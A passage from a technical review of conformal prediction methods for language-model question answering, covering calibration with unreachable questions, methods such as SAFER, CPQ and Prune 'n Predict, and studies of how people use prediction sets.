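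The SimpleQA row also shows that a small set can be misleading, because it may suggest a confident model. The SimpleQA sets held fewer than two answers on average because the model ran out of different answers to give, and nearly two-thirds of the sets contained no correct answer.

The reachable share rises slowly with model size. With the same questions and number of samples, it rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B over all six benchmarks. Qwen3-32B still reached only 36.6% of SimpleQA and 57.4% of PopQA. The strongest current models would probably do better, but a developer has to measure the reachable share for each system before choosing a target.

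Azizi also tried to predict which questions are reachable before the model answers them. A simple classifier uses each question's text to mark it as reachable or not, and the system calibrates only on questions marked reachable. If ρ is the share of these questions that are in fact unreachable, coverage among them lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 10% and ρ = 5%, coverage is between 85% and 95%.

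In 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 74% among the marked questions and 65% among all questions. The gain is modest because the classifier was weak, with an average AUROC of 0.67. The gain also comes from choosing easier questions, so it does not help a user whose question is not marked. Azizi notes that concurrent work by Li and colleagues on "feasibility-aware coverage" treats the same limit across the whole population of questions.

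### Leaving unreachable questions out of calibration

A developer can avoid the infinite threshold by removing unreachable questions from the calibration set. ConU, a 2024 method, does this, as Wang, Wang and colleagues explain in *SConU* (2025). ConU samples several answers to each question and bases each answer's nonconformity score on self-consistency, roughly how often the model repeats that answer. It sets the threshold using the scores of acceptable answers to the remaining calibration questions. For a new question, it returns the sampled answers whose scores are at or below the threshold.

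The guarantee applies only to reachable questions. If 85% of questions are reachable and ConU targets 90% coverage, overall coverage may be as low as 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. Users cannot tell which questions the guarantee covers, because they would need to know the correct answers. ConU's threshold removes rarely repeated answers, many of which may be wrong, but the guarantee limits only how often the threshold removes every acceptable answer to a reachable question.

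TRON, a related method from 2025, calibrates the number of samples but also ignores unreachable questions. In one test with the model OpenChat-3.5 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, more than 6% of the sampled pools would have lacked an acceptable answer when the user had allowed only 3%.

Wang and colleagues fix this by keeping every calibration question. For each one, they record how many samples the model needs to produce an acceptable answer. They sort these numbers and use the split conformal rank formula to choose how many samples to draw for new questions. On TriviaQA, they set a 10% limit on the share of questions whose sample pool contains no acceptable answer, and the measured rates for four models were between 8.4% and 8.8%.

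### Conformal Language Modeling and the choice of when to stop

A fixed number of samples wastes effort on easy questions. *Conformal Language Modeling* instead builds each set one answer at a time, with three adjustable thresholds:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model's probability for it, adjusted for length, is below the quality threshold.
3. Discard it if it overlaps too much with an answer already in the set, as measured by ROUGE-L.
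4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the set's confidence score has reached the stopping threshold.
5. If not, draw again, up to a maximum of 20 samples in the experiments.

The confidence score can simply be the number of answers in the set. Better versions use the highest probability among the answers, or the sum of their probabilities.

Calibration has to choose all three thresholds together. The method tries many combinations on the calibration questions, counts how often each one produces a set with no acceptable answer, and tests whether a count that low could be luck. Suppose there are 100 calibration questions and the user allows 10% misses. A combination whose true miss rate is exactly 10% would miss four or fewer questions with probability 2.4%, and five or fewer with probability 5.8%. If the confidence parameter δ is 0.05 and the developer tests only one combination, it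 passes only if it misses at most four questions.

Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The method corrects for this, keeping the chance that any bad combination passes to at most δ. Among those that pass, it picks the one that best balances small sets against few unnecessary samples. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds. This happens when the target is above the sampling ceiling, and may also happen when the calibration set is too small to certify a target just below that ceiling.

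The guarantee is stronger than ordinary coverage in one respect, because it holds with confidence 1 − δ for the particular thresholds the developer obtains, while ordinary coverage averages over calibration sets. But it requires the calibration questions to be independent, not just exchangeable.

The TriviaQA experiment used LLaMA-13B and counted an answer as acceptable only if it exactly matched a reference, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the allowed level on TriviaQA or on the other two tasks, radiology reports and news summaries. Averaged over risk levels, the two probability-based confidence scores gave TriviaQA sets less than half the size of those from the baseline that only counted samples.

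Steps 2 and 3 remove wrong candidates, but the guarantee would hold even if they removed none. The method favors small sets only when choosing among the combinations that pass the test. *Conformal Language Modeling* acknowledges that its coverage guarantee gives little information about individual responses.

For long outputs, the paper adds a guarantee that does limit wrong content. The method splits the sampled responses into sentences and keeps those whose confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, every sentence it keeps is correct, although it may keep none. The TriviaQA experiment omitted this step because the answers are too short to split.

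### SAFER's two risk levels

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) separates the search for an acceptable answer from the removal of unreliable ones. The user sets a risk level for each step. The first, α, limits how often the pool of sampled answers lacks an acceptable one. The second, β, limits how often the filter removes every acceptable answer from a pool that had one.

The first stage chooses the number of samples:

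1. Draw up to a maximum of M answers for each calibration question.
2. For each possible budget s from 1 to M, count the questions with no acceptable answer among their first s samples.
3. Turn each count into an upper bound on the true miss rate, with confidence 1 − δ, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on the binomial distribution.
4. Use the smallest budget whose bound is at most α. If even M samples give a bound above α, declare the target infeasible.

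With 1,000 calibration questions, α = 5% and δ = 0.05, a budget passes if at most 38 questions lack an acceptable answer. Trying many budgets does not weaken the confidence here, because drawing another sample never removes an acceptable answer. If the 150 unreachable questions in the earlier example are the count at the maximum budget, the upper bound is about 17%. SAFER would then reject risk levels of 10% and 15% but could accept 18%. This rejection applies to the target for the whole system, so it doesn't identify which questions the model cannot answer.

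The second stage computes an uncertainty score for each sampled answer by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Long answers therefore tend to look more uncertain than short ones. Using only calibration questions that were reachable within the chosen budget, SAFER finds the strictest cut-off for which

(questions that lose every acceptable answer + 1) / (reachable questions + 1) ≤ β.

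For new questions, the filter removes every answer with a score above the cut-off.

A final set contains an acceptable answer if the sampling succeeds and the filter then keeps one. The probability of both is at least (1−α)(1−β), so the combined miss rate is at most

1 − (1−α)(1−β) = α + β − αβ.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. If a user wants 90% coverage overall and allows a 5% error rate for sampling, the filter's error rate can be at most about 5.3%.

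Wang and colleagues state that this combined limit holds with confidence 1 − δ, but their proof does not fully support that. The sampling bound holds with that confidence for the chosen budget, but the filter's bound holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular cut-off can lose more than β.

SAFER was tested on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main experiments used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage. Half of the questions were used for calibration. An answer was acceptable if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

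| Benchmark | α (sampling) | β (filter) | Limit on misses | Measured misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 20% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| CoQA | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 27.4% |
| CoQA | 25% | 20% | 40.0% | 35.5% |

On TriviaQA with β = 10%, the filter reduced the average number of answers per question from 7.9 to 5.5. For every 100 questions, it removed about 240 answers, many of them probably wrong, but it also removed the last acceptable answer on at least eight questions. β limits only the loss of acceptable answers, so any number of the 5.5 that remain could be wrong.

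### Estimating what the samples have missed

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues describe a method called CPQ (Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle). It uses an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of answers the model has not yet given, to decide when to stop sampling. The Good–Turing formula gives this estimate by dividing the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. If many answers have appeared only once, others of similar probability are probably still unseen.

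If ten samples for the question about Sotorasib's target include six that mean G12C, two that mean G12D, and two other answers that appear once each, the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 0.2. Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more sample would reduce it, using 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples and N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. Here the estimated reduction is 2 × 1/100, or 0.02. CPQ stops sampling when this expected reduction is small enough. It uses part of the calibration data to choose the stopping point, so that the average number of samples stays within a budget.

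To handle unreachable questions, CPQ adds an "Everything Else" label that stands for all the answers the model has not given. A set with this label covers the question whatever the correct answer is. CPQ can therefore meet any coverage target, including one above the sampling ceiling, but the user learns little from a set that contains the label. The label's nonconformity score is 2 minus the missing mass, while a sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, so the label enters a set only after all the sampled answers have.

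The next table shows how often each method needed the label. Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with *Conformal Language Modeling* and a faster variant, SCOPE-Gen. They added the label to both of these methods and, in each comparison, gave CPQ the same average number of samples as the other method. The models were Mixtral-8x7B for the mathematics problems and LLaMA-3-8B for the other two tasks.

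| Task | Coverage target | CPQ | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Date understanding | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

CPQ had 95% coverage on GSM8K, and 16% of its sets included the label, so at least 79% listed the correct answer explicitly. Each task had only 250 or 300 questions, and results varied considerably between random splits. The 16% figure, for example, had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

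CPQ avoids the label partly by including more of the sampled answers, which makes the sets larger. Many of the extra answers are presumably wrong. The method was designed to produce fewer uninformative sets, and its coverage guarantee does not limit how many wrong answers a set can contain.

The missing mass is also misleading when the model is confidently wrong. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero even though the correct answer has not appeared. The theory behind CPQ's stopping rule assumes that the model's answers follow the true distribution of correct answers. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, because calibration corrects on average for departures from it, but the usefulness of the sets depends on it.

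Azizi tested how well such estimates identify unreachable questions after 50 samples, using 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of 0.550, hardly better than guessing, while a trained detector reached 0.780. At a 90% target, CPQ's calibration step added the catch-all label to 84.8% of the sets, but the correct answer was missing from the samples in only 38.4% of those cases. The trained detector added the label to 45.9% of the sets, correctly in 56.9% of those cases. These results are much less favourable to CPQ than those of its original experiments, probably because these factual benchmarks contain many questions on which a model repeats the same mistake.

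### Screening out unfamiliar questions

A calibrated sampling budget or threshold is reliable only if new questions resemble the calibration questions. SConU (selective conformal uncertainty) tests for this before building a set. It measures the model's uncertainty about the new question by the entropy of its answers, then calculates a p-value as for an answer option, with uncertainty in place of the nonconformity score. If only two of 99 calibration questions have uncertainty at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, and with a cut-off of 5% the system declines to answer. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, calibrated on all the others, contains the correct answer.

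Most of SConU's evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues calibrated on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested on 13 other subjects. The miss rate was meant to be at most 28%, but it was higher in most subjects and reached 83% in mathematics. After screening, the rate in mathematics was 15%. When the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, screening made little difference. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, it lowered the average miss rate from 10.2% to 9.4%, against a limit of 10%.

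The screen only removes questions, so whichever conformal method comes next must deal with the wrong candidates in the sets. A lower miss rate among the remaining questions has to be weighed against the number of questions the system declined. The screen detects only unusually high uncertainty, so it will pass a question from a new field if the model is confidently wrong about it. A high p-value does not prove that the question is exchangeable with the calibration data. Even if the question is exchangeable, the original coverage proof does not apply directly to questions that pass, because the system screens the new question but not the calibration questions.

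*Beyond Surface Statistics* tested SConU-Pro on free text, with ten samples per question from TriviaQA and CoQA. It also tested its own new score, which combines how often the answer appears with how much the question changes the model's predictions at each internal layer. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B with a 30% limit on misses.

| Score | TriviaQA misses | TriviaQA set size | CoQA misses | CoQA set size |
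|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 22.9% | 2.46 | 23.8% | 2.58 |
| SConU-Pro | 21.5% | 2.30 | 22.3% | 2.42 |
| Layer-based score | 19.2% | 1.98 | 22.6% | 2.09 |

The layer-based score gave the smallest sets on both benchmarks, so it ranked the candidates better. Even in the best result on TriviaQA, sets had about two distinct answers each, and almost one set in five contained no acceptable answer.

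### Paraphrases make sets look larger than they are

If a system counts every differently worded answer separately, a set can be large even when all its members mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues measured average set sizes before and after merging answers with the same meaning.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | CoQA before | CoQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.07 | 1.08 | 8.65 | 1.12 |
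| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.77 | 1.05 | 8.80 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.18 | 1.03 | 8.84 | 1.03 |

Between 86% and 89% of the members of the prediction sets were repetitions. Before merging, the largest model had the largest sets, which would normally suggest that it was the least certain. After merging, it had the smallest sets on TriviaQA and tied or nearly tied for the smallest on CoQA. A consistent model gives the same answer many times, so counting each copy makes it look uncertain. Set sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if they merge paraphrases in the same way.

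Merging removes repetition but not wrong answers, so nine copies of one mistake become a single mistake. Coverage stays the same as long as the answers merged together are all acceptable or all unacceptable. If the similarity test is too loose, it may merge "KRAS G12C" with "KRAS G12D", and the set loses the correct answer whenever the system keeps the wrong one. Calibration should therefore include the merging step, so that the measured miss rate includes these losses.

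The wording of a question can also affect set size. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) studied this for multiple-choice questions. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations and averaged its predictions over several rewordings of each question. Their sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities. Most of the reduction came from the classifier, while the rewordings mainly made the sets more stable.

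### The correctness rule changes the size of the set

Calibration depends on which answers count as correct, so a rule that rejects good answers makes the sets larger. Suppose a question asks which type of teacher is retiring, the reference answer is "secondary school teachers", and the model's most probable answer is "secondary school". Most people would accept that answer, but exact match rejects it, and calibration then uses the score of a less probable answer that matches the reference. When this happens on many calibration questions, the threshold becomes looser and lets more answers into the sets.

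Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured how often exact matching rejects acceptable answers on SQuAD, a benchmark whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They collected more than 23,000 human judgements on whether a model's answer could replace the reference answer without losing important information or adding anything misleading. The raters accepted 55% of the answers that did not match a reference exactly.

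They then built prediction sets from the scores of LUKE, a question-answering model that selects phrases from the passage. The table gives the average number of answers per question under four correctness rules. BEM is a small language model they trained on the human judgements to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

| Correctness rule in calibration | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
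|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD reference answers | 5.31 | 11.31 | 18.16 |
| SQuAD references plus human equivalence labels | 2.02 | 4.31 | 8.41 |
| BEM | 2.16 | 4.26 | 8.74 |
| Token F1 | 2.97 | 6.86 | 13.92 |

At the 90% target, adding the human labels reduced the average set from 11.31 answers to 4.31, with the same question-answering model and scores. The sets shrank because the labels marked as correct some answers that the model had already ranked near the top, which allowed a stricter threshold. Unlike merging paraphrases, a stricter threshold can remove wrong answers, although the guarantee still limits only how often a set has no acceptable answer.

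A more lenient rule nearly always gives smaller sets, so the reduction is an improvement only if the answers the rule accepts are correct. Token F1 scores "P is not equal to NP" at 0.84 when the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different mathematical statement. Accepting such answers can lower true coverage, so Bulian and colleagues applied a statistical correction for false acceptances when they used token F1 or BEM. All four rules met their coverage targets. BEM agreed with the human raters on about 90% of answer pairs, compared with 76% for token F1 at its standard cut-off, which probably explains why BEM's sets were so much smaller after the correction.

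The rule for deciding which answers are acceptable also changes the measured miss rate. In one of SAFER's TriviaQA tests with LLaMA-3.1-8B, using α = 50% and β = 5%, the miss rate was 14.9% with ROUGE-L, 17.3% with a language-model judge, and 17.8% when the answer and the reference had to entail each other. All three rates were far below the limit of 52.5%, so the guarantee held under each definition of "acceptable".

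## Can people and programs act on a set of answers?

Papers that propose single-answer guarantees often argue that prediction sets are hard to act on. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) calls the sets "not inherently actionable due to unreliable candidates", and *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says such candidates severely limit the sets' practical effectiveness. Both papers propose methods for accepting or rejecting a single answer, and both support this claim about prediction sets by citing experiments in which people used the sets to help them make decisions.

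Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, also use the phrase "not inherently actionable", but for a different reason. Many applications need a single output, and a set may contain several. They propose showing the set to a person, who makes the final choice. An earlier trial by the same group tested whether this helps.

### Do sets help people choose?

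Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three labelling tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The target coverage of the conformal sets matched the coverage of the top-three lists, so the sets differed mainly in being smaller on average and varying in size with the model's uncertainty.

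Participants given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than those given top-three lists. The effect size in the table is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy of model's top answer | Mean set size | Effect size against top three | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
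| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

The gains over people working alone were larger, with effect sizes between 0.8 and 1.0. Sets clearly sped up the names task, but people without help finished the emotions task fastest.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less well-tuned method that raised the mean set size from 2.49 to 2.77 at the same coverage target. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% accuracy of people who always saw three labels. For a given set size, people did about equally well with either method, but the less well-tuned method produced fewer single-label sets.

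These results show that a set can be useful advice, but not that it is better advice than a single answer, because no group saw only the model's top label. On the emotions and names tasks, the top label was more accurate than the people, including those who had the sets. People were more accurate than the top label only on the objects task.

### Do sets help every group equally?

In the second study, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether the benefit was evenly spread. They recruited 600 people for three new tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a short biography, and recognizing the emotion in a voice recording. They grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by gender. Some participants worked without prediction sets, some saw sets built with one threshold for all groups, and others saw sets built with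 a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds give every group the promised coverage, which many researchers had treated as the standard of fairness.

The study measured the benefit to each group by comparing the odds of a correct answer with and without sets. An odds ratio of 1.34 means that the sets raised the odds by 34%. The last column below divides the highest group's odds ratio by the lowest group's, so 1 would mean that all groups benefited equally.

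| Task | Threshold | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in mean set size | Highest odds ratio ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Shared | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Shared | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
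| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds nearly equalized coverage but made the benefits less equal on every task, probably because of set size. If the model does badly on one group, raising that group's coverage with the same model and score requires adding labels to its sets, and larger sets help people less. With separate thresholds, the odds ratio was 1.37 for photographs of younger people and 0.91 for photographs of older people. The second figure suggests that the sets made participants do worse, although it was not statistically significant.

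Calibrating separately within each category therefore has a drawback that can't be seen from the coverage theorem. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes, or the frequency of one-option sets, instead. Their evidence is a correlation across a handful of experiments. The ratio in the last column is also a rough measure, because it compares the two most extreme groups and chance alone would push it above 1. The results point in the same direction across three unrelated tasks, which is more persuasive than any single figure.

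### How far do the experiments support the citation?

Both studies support the view that a person or program has to turn a set into one action, and the second also supports *LEC*'s remark that sets can have unequal effects. Sets improved accuracy on every task in the first study and helped most groups in the second, so neither study shows that sets have little practical value. The argument that unreliable candidates make sets unusable comes from *LEC* and *COIN*, not these studies, although the harm from larger sets is consistent with it.

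None of the six tasks involved answers written by a language model. Three used text, but their models were classifiers that assigned one of 10 or 20 fixed labels, built on the older language models BERT or RoBERTa. The sets were also much more selective than many sets from language models. They contained between about 8% and 25% of the possible labels, while the sets in Mariya's medical study contained 63% to 89% of the options at a similar coverage level. Ruling out 18 of 20 labels helps a person much more than ruling out one option in four.

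Sets of free-text answers are also harder to use when they omit the correct answer. Participants in both studies could see every possible label and choose one outside the set, but someone who reads three sampled answers to an open question has no list of other answers to choose from if all three are wrong.

### What does a decision maker need to know?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) approach the question through decision theory in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. In their example, a doctor advises patients remotely from photographs of skin conditions. Each possible action has a loss that depends on the true condition, and the best action has the lowest expected loss. To find it, the doctor needs the probability of each condition, given everything known about the patient. The doctor may be right to act on a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing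 a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis.

Every mistake counted equally in the trials above, so a gain in accuracy does not necessarily mean better decisions where some mistakes are far more serious than others.

A doctor needs to know which answer in a prediction set is most likely and how likely that particular set is to contain the right answer, but the set provides neither piece of information. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which marginal coverage does not justify.

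Two sensible people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same set. Suppose conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a system with 95% coverage returns the set {B, C}. One doctor divides the 95% between B and C in proportion to their priors, which gives B a probability of 63%. Another ignores the priors and treats the two as equally likely, which gives B 50%. If a treatment is worthwhile only when B is at least 60% likely, only the first doctor prescribes it.

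Neither calculation is correct in general. The right probability of B depends on how often B is true when the system returns {B, C}, and the doctor could learn that only from records of earlier sets and outcomes. With ten labels there are 1,024 possible sets, so most would have few records or none.

People also use sets in less formal ways. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues discuss, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set first and considered only its members. Clinicians interviewed for another study wanted sets mainly for ruling dangerous conditions in or out. These uses save attention, which helps when there are hundreds of labels and little time. The lack of ranking within a set also matters less, because the person examines each member.

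The obvious alternative to a set is to show the doctor the model's probabilities. If they are accurate and the doctor has no information beyond the model's input, the doctor can act on them. Both conditions often fail. Correcting a model's overconfident probabilities for many labels at once can take an impractical amount of data. Doctors may also have seen or heard things that are missing from the input, and then even accurate model probabilities are wrong given what the doctor knows. A set has the same weakness because it also leaves out what only the doctor knows.

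Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way for someone who wants the best average result to use a prediction set, and that research on conformal prediction has mostly ignored this problem. They do not conclude that people should avoid prediction sets, since nobody can be sure that people would use probabilities well either.

### Preparing for the worst answer in the set

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for a more cautious decision maker, who accepts a lower average payoff to get one they can count on with high probability. If this person knows only the set and its coverage guarantee, the best rule is to find each action's worst payoff over the answers in the set, then take the action whose worst payoff is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule does better against the least favourable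 data compatible with the coverage guarantee, if the allowed miss rate α is below 50%.

The following payoffs are invented for illustration. A doctor has four possible actions, and the patient has condition A, B or C.

| Action | Payoff if A | Payoff if B | Payoff if C | Worst case in {A, B} | Worst case in {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat for B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
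| Combined treatment | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Refer to hospital | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the set is {A}, the doctor treats for A and expects a payoff of 10. If it is {A, B}, the combined treatment is best and guarantees 6 as long as the set contains the patient's condition. If it is {A, B, C}, the doctor refers the patient and is sure of 4. Each set leads to a different action, even though two of the sets contain more than one condition.

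Whenever the set contains the true condition, the payoff is at least the worst case that the doctor planned for. So 90% coverage guarantees at least that payoff for at least 90% of patients on average. The payoff guarantee assumes only exchangeability, as the coverage guarantee does.

A doctor who cares about the average payoff needs more information than the set provides. Suppose the set is {A, B} and the true probabilities of A, B and C are 80%, 15% and 5%. Treating for A has an expected payoff of 8.0, compared with 5.75 for the combined treatment. If the probabilities are instead 50%, 45% and 5%, the expected payoff of treating for A falls to 5.0, while the combined treatment stays at 5.75. The set is the same in both cases, so the doctor cannot use it alone to choose the better treatment.

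Kiyani and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the sets are well designed, a cautious decision maker can do as well with them as with full knowledge of the probabilities. The argument starts from any policy that assigns each patient an action and a minimum payoff, where the actual payoff reaches that minimum at least 90% of the time. Each patient's set then consists of all conditions under which the chosen action would reach the minimum. The true condition is in this set exactly when the actual payoff reaches the minimum, so the sets have at least 90% coverage. Applying the worst-case rule to these sets guarantees a minimum payoff at least as high as the original policy's.

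The best sets therefore depend on the payoffs. Once a doctor has chosen the combined treatment, adding B to a set that contains A does not lower the payoff, because the treatment works equally well for both. Ordinary conformal sets include every option that passes a probability threshold, regardless of the payoffs. Kiyani and colleagues' Risk-Averse Calibration uses the payoffs to build the sets. Its coverage guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the payoffs it can guarantee are then lower.

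This defence has limits. The rule doesn't account for how bad outcomes get in the remaining 10% of cases, so a small disappointment and a disaster count the same. Adding an option to a set can also never raise the worst-case payoff, and a wrong option can lower it. In the example, a needless C lowers it from 6 to 4. So for a cautious user, *LEC* is partly right to complain about unreliable candidates.

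The defence is weakest when the only options are to give one answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 10, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 4. If the set has two or more answers, any of them could score 0, so the cautious choice is to abstain. If it has only one, the choice is to give that answer. This rule therefore accepts only single-answer sets, with the same weak bound on their error rate.

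### Programs that need one value

A program usually has less freedom than a doctor to act on a set of answers. If a language model has to choose which software tool to call or which number to write in a database field, the next step in the pipeline accepts only one value.

In an example from the slides for *Prune 'n Predict*, a customer asks a bank's chatbot about the grace period for a mortgage payment, and the prediction set contains "15 days" and "1 month". The chatbot could advise the customer to pay within 15 days, which is safe under either answer. But if the grace period has to be entered in a database field, no single value is safe under both answers. The developer can send uncertain cases to a person or find a way to reduce the set to one answer.

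*Prune 'n Predict* does the second by asking the model again:

1. Build a prediction set for the multiple-choice question, usually with 95% coverage.
2. If the set is empty, has one option or has every option, keep the model's original answer.
3. Otherwise, delete the options outside the set and reletter the rest, starting from A.
4. Put the shortened question to the model as a new question and return its answer.

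The idea comes from an experiment on questions with 15 options, in which the accuracy of three models rose almost steadily as more wrong options were deleted at random. Conformal pruning is less favourable because it sometimes deletes the right option, and the wrong options it removes are ones to which the model had already assigned low probabilities.

Whether asking again helps depends on the balance between these effects. Suppose the model first answered 240 of 400 questions correctly, and pruning then shortens the list of options for all 400 but deletes the right option from 20. The model can now be right on at most 380. If it gets 70% of those 380 right, it has 266 correct answers, a gain of 26. If it gets 60% right, it has 228, a loss of 12, and it needs about 63% to break even.

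The main experiments tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks: MMLU; ToolAlpaca, in which the model picks a software tool; and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The researchers also added wrong answers to make versions with 10 and 15 options. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with ordinary probability scores.

| Benchmark | Options | Mean set size | Right option missing from set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
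|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 2.56 | 4.3% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| MMLU | 15 | 7.69 | 4.6% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| ToolAlpaca | 4 | 1.17 | 2.9% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| ToolAlpaca | 15 | 1.97 | 3.5% | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 3.34 | 4.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 10.61 | 5.3% | 37.2% | 37.2% |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, benchmark and number of options, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. Nine of the increases were statistically significant, but none of the decreases were. The largest decrease was 1.3 points, for Phi-3 on TruthfulQA with ten options.

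The gains came almost entirely from questions with more options. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy changed by 0.0 points with four options, 1.5 with ten and 1.9 with fifteen. All nine significant gains were on questions to which the researchers had added wrong options. The number of options left after pruning also mattered. On the 15-option ToolAlpaca questions, pruning left Llama-3 with about two options and accuracy rose by 6.4 points, while on TruthfulQA it left more than ten and accuracy did not change. The method therefore looks more useful for choosing among many tools than for answering ordinary exam questions.

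*Prune 'n Predict* suggests that accuracy sometimes fell because pruning had deleted the right option. With ordinary probability scores, deleting it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model's original answer is the option with the highest probability, so every non-empty set includes it. If pruning deletes the right option, the original answer was already wrong, and the model loses only the chance to correct it. The decreases must come from the second round, when the model switches from a right answer that is still available to a wrong one.

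The paper also reports results with scores from a small neural network trained to make the sets smaller. These scores may rank the options differently from the model, so deleting options can remove an answer that the model would have got right. Accuracy still rose in 24 of the 27 combinations, by up to 7.2 points. For Llama-3 on four-option TruthfulQA, the learned scores reduced the mean set size from 3.34 to 2.69 but left the right option out of 7.6% of sets. Accuracy after asking again was 55.4%, almost the same as with the ordinary scores.

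Developers could repeat the process until one option remains, but each round may delete the right answer. To keep a 95% chance that it survives two rounds, they could allow each round a 2.5% chance of deleting it, but this would leave larger sets. Reusing the same calibration questions in both rounds can also invalidate the guarantee.

Even after a single round, the program's answer has no useful error bound. The 95% guarantee applies to the set before the model is asked again, and the model can still choose a wrong answer from it. On the 15-option TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3's sets contained the right answer 94.7% of the time, but its final answer was wrong 62.8% of the time.

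## How does a guarantee on single accepted answers differ from coverage?

A program that needs one value can take the model's own answer and decide only whether to use it. A selective system does this in three steps:

1. The model gives one answer to the question.
2. The system computes one uncertainty score for that answer.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the system accepts the answer and passes it on. Otherwise it abstains.

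Suppose the score is semantic entropy and the threshold is 0.5. If nine of ten sampled answers to the Sotorasib question mean G12C and one means G12D, the entropy is 0.33 and the system gives its answer. If the split is seven to three, the entropy is 0.61 and the system abstains. The threshold only determines whether the system gives its answer, so using it can prevent the system from giving a wrong answer but can't correct that answer.

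Calibration needs each calibration question's uncertainty score and whether the model's answer was wrong under the correctness rule. Wang and colleagues calibrate on these pairs in *LEC*. Here, an unreachable question, which has an infinite score when calibrating prediction sets, counts as one the model got wrong. The error rate can still be low with many such questions, as long as the system abstains on them.

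### From Chow's rule to language models

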